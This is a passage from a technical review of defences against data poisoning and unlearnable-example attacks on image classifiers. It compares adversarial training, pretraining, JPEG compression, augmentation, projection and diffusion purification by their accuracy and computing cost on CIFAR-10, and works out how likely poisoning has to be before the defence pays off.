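The training algorithm adds one step to adversarial training. After the usual PGD search on each batch, it solves a small convex problem to find the most harmful weighting that α and r permit for the resulting losses, then updates the network on the weighted loss. It uses the largest loss in the batch in place of the maximum loss M. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training takes less than 6% longer than adversarial training. When α and r are both zero, the method reduces to adversarial training.

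Bennouna and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10. In some settings they kept only a quarter of the training data, flipped 10% of the training labels at random, or perturbed the test images by up to 0.1 in ℓ2 distance. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Setting | Standard training | Adversarial training | Holistic robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
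| No corruption | 9.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Perturbed test images | 35.4 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Small sample, flipped labels | 28.8 | 30.1 | 25.3 |
| Small sample, perturbed test images | 43.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| Small sample, flipped labels, perturbed test images | 52.2 | 40.6 | 36.6 |

Holistic robust training has the lowest error in every row, but part of its lead may come from tuning. Bennouna and colleagues used validation data to choose among 64 settings for their own method and four for adversarial training.

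The gain on flipped labels is surprising because the method gives the most weight to examples with the highest losses, and wrongly labelled examples usually have high losses. Li and colleagues raise this objection to a closely related method. They show that when the test data has not shifted, that method reduces to a variant of averaging only the largest losses, whereas a method from robust statistics would try to limit the influence of suspicious points. Yet a version of holistic robust training that uses only α also reached 25.3% on the small sample with flipped labels. One possible reason is that the maximum-loss term discourages very confident predictions, which would make it harder for the network to memorise false labels.

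Bennouna and colleagues used only random label flips in their poisoning experiments, so they never tested the method on delusive poisons. A defence against a delusive attack within the budget needs no allowance for outliers, so only the KL term could improve on ordinary adversarial training. It is an open question whether that term would recover more clean accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

The KL term is meant to counter robust overfitting, in which a network in long adversarial training keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had drawn attention to the problem, and Bennouna and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. Test error under attack rose from 46.8% at the best point in training to 53.9% after 200 passes through the data. With a positive r, it rose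 only from 47.8% to 49.6%. Stopping adversarial training early gave a still lower error of 46.9%.

To explain the effect, Bennouna and colleagues split the overfitting gap, the expected difference between adversarial loss on test data and on training data, into two parts:

G_adv = G_std + G_shift, with G_shift ≥ 0.

G_std is the gap that standard training would have if its training data were the adversarial examples. The second part, G_shift, compares the effects of perturbations aimed at two models, each adversarially trained on a separate, independent sample. It is the expected difference in the first model's loss on the second sample when the perturbations are aimed at the first model rather than the second. G_shift cannot be negative, because no perturbations raise the first model's loss more than those aimed at it. It is large when a model has adapted too closely to the particular perturbations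 used in its training.

The proof assumes that if the trained model's adversarial examples were held fixed, no other model would do better on them. This holds for convex losses, as in logistic regression, but not in general for neural networks. The result compares adversarial training with standard training on adversarial examples, so it does not prove that adversarial training overfits more than standard training on the original images.

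A defender who cares only about clean accuracy may be less exposed to robust overfitting than these figures suggest. For the training images themselves, the bound holds without any sampling error, so

R(f, D) ≤ [adversarial loss on the poisoned training images] + [R(f, D) − loss on their clean originals].

The second bracket is an ordinary generalisation gap that involves no adversary. Robust overfitting weakens the guarantee only as far as it also widens this gap.

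### Newer results on Wasserstein balls, contamination and sampling

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, limit the average perturbation rather than the perturbation of each point, and keep the KL radius. Their certificate has the same form as that of Bennouna and colleagues, including the covering number m. They argue that m is smaller than the number of colour values suggests, because real images vary in far fewer directions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. Even so, with 16 balls per direction, m is 16^26, or about 2 × 10^31, and the radius r would have to be around 10^27 for 50,000 images. Their theorems assume that the training sample is clean and that only the test data are perturbed. By the triangle inequality, the theorems would also cover poisoned training data if the defender added the attacker's average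 budget to their own.

Li and colleagues' result also covers corrupted training data. They handle the two problems separately, using robust statistics against outliers in the training set and the norm penalty against shifts in the test distribution. The attacker may replace up to a share α of the training examples, where α is less than half, so a delusive attack on every image falls outside the theorem. For linear models with convex losses of limited slope, their algorithm needs roughly d/α examples in d dimensions and solves the robust problem with an error proportional to √α. The error also grows with the spread of the data and the size of the best weights, but it does not depend on a maximum loss. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on a closer setting, in which the training data contain both outliers and small perturbations and the test data are clean.

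Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that the lowest adversarial risk achievable on a random sample has approximately normal fluctuations around its expected value when the sample is large. That expected value may differ from the true risk, so they prove a second theorem, for a smoothed version of the problem, in which the fluctuations are around that version's population value. Both theorems require the transport problem to have an essentially unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove that it does when there are two classes whose densities and supports meet certain conditions. Their samples come from the clean distribution, so only the test data are perturbed. The theorems would also cover poisoned data if they were drawn independently from D̂, as when the attacker adds a fixed pattern to every image of a class. The theory allows every possible classifier,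 so it does not describe what a particular network would achieve.

### Checking a trained network on held-out images

A defender who wants a number for one trained network can avoid the covering argument by setting aside n poisoned images before training. The network makes at least as many adversarial errors on these images as ordinary errors on their clean originals, so with 95% confidence the clean error rate is at most

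(adversarial error on the held-out images) + √( ln 20 / (2n) ).

For 1,000 images, the second term is 3.9 percentage points, so a network that withstands every permitted change on 47% of them would have a clean accuracy of at least 43%. This guarantee is loose but much more informative than the certificates that cover all weights at once. If up to a fraction α of the held-out images may be outliers, the defender adds α to the risk bound.

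The calculation requires the true worst point in each ball, which PGD may miss. It also assumes that the network is independent of the held-out originals. This assumption fails if the defender uses the same images to decide when to stop training. It may also fail if the attacker designs the perturbations from the whole dataset, because the poisoned training images then contain information about the held-out ones. The effect is probably small unless the attacker sets out to exploit it.

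## What does the defence cost, and do cheaper ones work?

Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy even when nobody has poisoned the data. In 2021 experiments by Tao and colleagues, PGD training raised a ResNet-18's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 14.8%.

### The price on clean data

The loss of accuracy depends on the version of the defence. In the same experiments, FAT lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and GAIRAT by 12.7. For PGD training, the same group's 2022 experiments found a loss of 12.1 points, and Zhu and colleagues reported 9.4. All of these figures are for a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255, and a smaller radius lowers accuracy less.

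A bigger network helps a little. Under adversarial training on clean data, Tao and colleagues got 85.8% accuracy from a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 82.2% from a ResNet-18 and 77.2% from a VGG-16. More data also helps, with diminishing returns. The ResNet-18 scored 71.0% with a fifth of CIFAR-10, 81.6% with four fifths and 82.2% with all of it. Researchers sometimes add real or generated images to raise accuracy further. A defender with only poisoned data may have no clean source for these images, and a generator trained on poisoned images may reproduce the poison.

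Adversarial training also gives some protection against attacks at test time. The standard network that scored 94.23% on clean images in 2022 got every image wrong under a 20-step PGD attack, while the adversarially trained one got 50.6% right. A developer who expects such attacks might use adversarial training even if poisoning were not a concern. Tao and colleagues concede that the drop in accuracy makes it less practical where such attacks are rare and clean accuracy matters most.

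An average drop in accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. A loss of 9.4 points over ten classes could mean 5 points on nine of them and 49 on the tenth. Tao and colleagues suggest fairness-aware versions of adversarial training to narrow such gaps, though they did not test any. A defender with clean test images should at least check the accuracy for each class.

### Is the price unavoidable?

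Tsipras and colleagues hold that robustness inherently reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs when weak features carry information about the label, while Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the loss. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Tsipras and colleagues base their argument on distributions whose classes overlap once an adversary has perturbed the inputs. Photographs of different classes are too far apart to overlap at the usual perturbation limit, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for them, but it may be too hard to learn from 50,000 examples.

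The 2022 results on hypocritical perturbations support Tsipras and colleagues' account of which features a network gives up in adversarial training. When the perturbations made the network use the weak features again, the loss of clean accuracy fell by about half. This doesn't show that a better training method would have to give up the same features.

The 8 points that a defender has to give up in the Gaussian model also depend on the classes overlapping, so the unavoidable loss may be smaller for photographs.

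### Computing time

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does each weight update. With seven steps per update, adversarial training therefore takes about eight times as many passes as standard training. Tao and colleagues took 25.9 minutes to train the standard classifier used for their attacks on CIFAR-10. At the same speed, adversarial training would take about three and a half hours, and training at four radii plus one standard run for comparison would take about 14 hours.

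A single-step search takes only two passes per update, but it can fail badly when the radius is slightly too small. Huang and colleagues report that at large radii (16/255 or 24/255), adversarial training has trouble converging even on CIFAR-10.

### Adding clean data

The simplest alternative is to dilute the poisoned data with clean images. Tao and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that comes with many extra training examples. Accuracy rose with the number of clean images under both standard and adversarial training, and they recommend combining clean data with adversarial training.

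Adding poisoned images to clean ones helps little under standard training, so keeping them is worthwhile mainly for a defender who uses adversarial training and has few clean images.

A defender who discards the poisoned images needs no assumption about the attacker, because the model's performance then depends only on ordinary generalisation from the clean sample. This guarantee is stronger than the adversarial-risk bound, but it requires knowing which images are clean.

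A few clean images may also be enough to repair a network already trained on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues, in their review *SoK*, call unlearnability "shallow" when the network has low accuracy only at its current weights and a small change to them restores the knowledge. They argue that tests of unlearnable data should cover nearby weights too.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A network that someone else has already trained on clean photographs contains information from clean data. *When Priors Backfire* trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last two columns add JPEG compression of the training images, at medium and very low quality. TUE is a version of error-minimising noise designed to transfer better, and LSP is the patch noise of Yu and colleagues.

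| Training data | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, JPEG quality 50 | Pretrained, JPEG quality 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | – | 84.10 | 80.03 | 73.95 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 69.91 | 74.46 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 79.70 | 75.11 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 78.34 | 75.33 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 | 63.48 | 71.00 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 68.39 | 72.88 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 17.12 | 68.08 |

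Pretraining alone removes nearly all the damage from TUE and hardly any from GUE. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained layers already extract the content of the picture, so the network is less likely to learn the shortcut. Accuracy fell steadily as these layers were replaced one after another with random ones. The choice of pretraining data also matters. On error-minimising noise, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.6% accuracy, while one pretrained on house numbers reached only 28.3%.

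Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, went further and froze some of the pretrained layers. Freezing the first two of four blocks gave 64.9% accuracy on error-minimising noise, 67.1% on NTGA, 79.3% on autoregressive noise and 45.8% on REM. Without frozen layers, accuracy was at most 18.5% on any of these poisons. Freezing the first two blocks lowered accuracy on clean data from 93.4% to 90.5%, but it saved computing time. Freezing the last two blocks helped much less, and accuracy on autoregressive noise was still only 12.4%.

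Wang and colleagues trace the effect to a mismatch of frequencies. The energy of natural images lies mostly in slow changes of brightness and colour, and the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to those. The poisons have relatively more energy in fine detail. To see how much of a perturbation δ gets through, they measured

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖,

where Φ(x) is a layer's output. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned data, this ratio grew from layer to layer. In the pretrained network it stayed low, and the early features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

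These measurements suggest a way to get a guarantee with less computation. If no permitted perturbation could move the frozen features by more than κ, the clean features would lie within κ of the poisoned ones. The adversarial-risk bound would then apply to the upper layers alone, with radius κ, and the defender could search for worst-case perturbations in feature space. But κ has to cover every permitted perturbation, and Wang and colleagues measured only existing poisons. The true κ is probably large, because ordinary pretrained networks have adversarial examples.

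Attackers have already adapted. Crafting error-minimising noise on a pretrained network lowered accuracy only from 61.8% to 59.8%, but BAIT, the new attack in *When Priors Backfire*, cuts it to 14.4%. BAIT computes one pattern per class. It optimises the pattern for "ship", for example, so that a picture of a cat carrying it is classified as "ship", which means the pattern has to override the pretrained network's recognition of the cat. Wang and colleagues present an attack that imitates natural textures in the early layers. Both attacks keep to a budget of 8/255, so the adversarial-risk bound covers them at the matched radius, but neither pretraining nor freezing offers a comparable guarantee.

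### Compressing the images

Compression needs no outside data. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) applied greyscale conversion and JPEG compression to training images before standard training. This restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73% across 12 poisoning methods, about what adversarial training achieves. Greyscale conversion works on poisons that vary gradually across the image, and JPEG compression works on those made of fine detail.

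JPEG splits an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of every wave to a multiple of some step q. Fine waves are usually weak in natural images and round to zero, so a small shift c in their strength mostly disappears. The strength of slow waves varies a lot between images, so the same shift moves a fraction c/q of them over a rounding boundary. Their average after rounding still moves by about c, and a class-wide pattern of slow waves survives. Converting to greyscale can remove such a pattern if it consists of tints that cancel when the colours are mixed, but an attacker can avoid that by changing all three colours together.

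The defender also has to pick the right kind of compression, which is hard without clean images to test on. Heavier compression makes the choice matter less but lowers accuracy. In the table above, quality 10 brings accuracy under every poison, even BAIT, to within 6 points of the clean figure, but lowers accuracy on clean data by 10.2 points. Adversarial training lowers it by about as much, but compression takes almost no computing time. *When Priors Backfire* describes the visible damage to the images at quality 10 as pronounced. At quality 20, accuracy under BAIT was still only 27.5%, so a small change in the setting can remove the protection.

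### Augmentation and projection

Ordinary augmentation adds almost no computation but is a weak defence. Zhu and colleagues found that it barely affects existing poisons. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised the pretrained network's accuracy on error-minimising noise from 61.8% to 68.7% without lowering its accuracy on clean data. Cutout reduced accuracy on the same noise to 51.6%.

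Stronger methods choose augmentations that raise the network's loss. UEraser (2023) transforms each image in several random ways and trains on the version with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over image transformations instead of a ball of small perturbations. The search needs one forward pass per candidate and no backward passes. A variant that keeps the strong transformations but skips the search also works well.

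Automatic augmentation normally searches for transformations that lower the training loss. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) points out that error-minimising noise also lowers this loss, so the search would tend to select transformations that leave the noise intact. The paper instead learns combinations of transformations with an adversarial objective, which maximises the loss. It does this before training starts, so the search does not have to run during every training step.

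*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* uses a much smaller network for the adversarial computation. The defender adversarially trains a two-layer network on the poisoned data, then uses PGD on that network to compute noise that is hard for it to learn from. The defender adds this noise to the images and trains the real network on them with strong augmentation. Only the small network is involved in the compute-heavy searches, and the paper reports that the method can beat adversarial training. The method relies on a simple network being able to learn the poison, so it has no guarantee against poisons that such a network can't learn.

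Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use the same weakness more directly. They fit a logistic regression to the poisoned images and collect its weights in a matrix with one column per class. A QR decomposition turns the columns into perpendicular unit vectors, which form a matrix Q. Every training image then becomes

x′ = x − QQᵀx.

If a class pattern r lies in the space that Q spans, x + r and x give the same x′, so the operation removes the pattern. It removes only ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but the regression may also have learned some real features, and those are removed too.

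The results match what the algebra predicts. With class-wise error-minimising noise, a vision transformer reached 76.0% accuracy after the projection, 76.4% after adversarial training and 12.2% after standard training. With a separate perturbation for each image, the projection gave 60.2% and adversarial training 75.4%. On REM, the projection gave 37.3% and adversarial training 78.0%. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) notes that the projection is also weak against autoregressive noise, which no linear classifier can separate, and proposes nonlinear transformations for such cases.

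### Purification

In purification, the defender tries to rebuild the clean image. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, so the defender adds noise to each poisoned image and uses the model to remove it, hoping this will remove the poison too.

The noise alone cannot hide the worst perturbations. Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value. The total variation distance between the noisy clean image and the noisy poisoned one, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable, is

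2Φ( ‖δ‖ / (2s) ) − 1,

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has Euclidean length 1.74. With s = 0.25, which already makes an image very grainy, the distance is above 0.999. Purification therefore depends on the model's idea of what a natural image looks like, and this comes from its training data.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports that its diffusion-based defence gave higher accuracy than every other countermeasure it compared, on all datasets and poisons except CIFAR-10 poisoned with REM, where compression scored 0.6 points higher. The other countermeasures did well on some poisons and badly on others. The paper also stresses that its diffusion model, unlike the earlier purification method AVATAR, does not need the unprotected originals, which matters because a defender who had them would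 not need a defence.

Another defence uses variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. One method, D-VAE, limits how much information the code can carry in order to separate the perturbation from the image. Wang and colleagues credit purification with strong restoration but criticise its complex models and need for auxiliary data. It also provides no bound on clean risk.

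### How likely must poisoning be?

A defender who uses adversarial training pays for it whether or not the data are poisoned, much like an insurance premium. Let p be the probability that someone has poisoned the training set. Write C for the accuracy that the defence costs on clean data, and G for what it gains on poisoned data:

C = A_std(D) − A_adv(D), G = A_adv(D̂) − A_std(D̂).

Adversarial training has the higher expected accuracy when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, or

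p > C / (C + G).

For L2C in the 2021 experiments, C is 9.44 points and G is 67.08 points, so poisoning has to be at least 12.3% likely for the defence to break even. The table gives this probability for all six poisons.

| Poison | PGD training (%) | FAT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2C | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| P1 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| P2 | 27.1 | 20.6 |
| P3 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| P4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| P5 | 11.3 | 8.5 |

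The defence is harder to justify against weaker poisons. For the hypocritical perturbation of 2022, which leaves a standard network at 75.9% accuracy, the break-even probability is 50%. Poisoning only part of a dataset usually does so little harm to standard training that G may be close to zero or negative, so p should count only attacks on nearly the whole training set. Few developers who collect images from many sources would put p above 10%, but someone training on a released dataset that its owner has deliberately poisoned to protect it should put p close to 100%.

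Freezing the early layers of a pretrained network can become worthwhile at a lower probability of poisoning than adversarial training does. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points, and by Wang and colleagues' figures it beats training from scratch once the probability of error-minimising noise reaches 5.8%, or 9.1% for REM. At some higher probability, adversarial training becomes the better choice because it recovers more accuracy on both poisons.

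Expected accuracy may be the wrong measure for a developer who needs a minimum accuracy. If the minimum is 80%, PGD training would meet it with or without L2C poisoning, while standard training would fail whenever the data were poisoned. If the minimum is 90%, PGD training would fall short even on clean data.

It is usually better to run standard training first, measure accuracy on clean test images, and switch to adversarial training only if accuracy has collapsed. With as few as 50 images, the measured accuracy is within 19 points of the true one with 95% confidence, which is enough to tell the 16% accuracy expected under L2C poisoning from the 95% expected on clean data. If L2C poisoning is 5% likely, the expected accuracy is 90.7% for standard training, 85.1% for adversarial training and 94.0% for checking first. At that likelihood, checking first takes on average about 1.4 times the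 computation of standard training, compared with 8 times for always using adversarial training.

A defender without clean images can test the training set. The linear-fit test in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* flags the set as poisoned if a linear network classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly. On clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a linear network classifies less than half of the training images correctly. Random crops and flips can hide the pattern from a linear network, so the paper uses a two-layer network in that case. A three-layer network would fit clean data too well for the test to work.

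Its other test adds half the colour range to every value in the training images, which ruins the picture but leaves the poison in place. The defender trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images and tests it on unshifted images held out from the same collection. A network that still scores above 70% has probably learned the poison.

Neither test is certain to catch a new attack, but even an imperfect test can change which training method is the better choice. Suppose poisoning is 30% likely, and a test misses one poisoned dataset in five but never raises a false alarm. If the data pass, the probability of poisoning falls to 7.9%, and standard training has the higher expected accuracy against all six poisons in the table. If poisoning was initially 60% likely, it is still 23% likely after the data pass. In that case, PGD training is still better than standard training against every poison except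 P2, and FAT is still better against all six.
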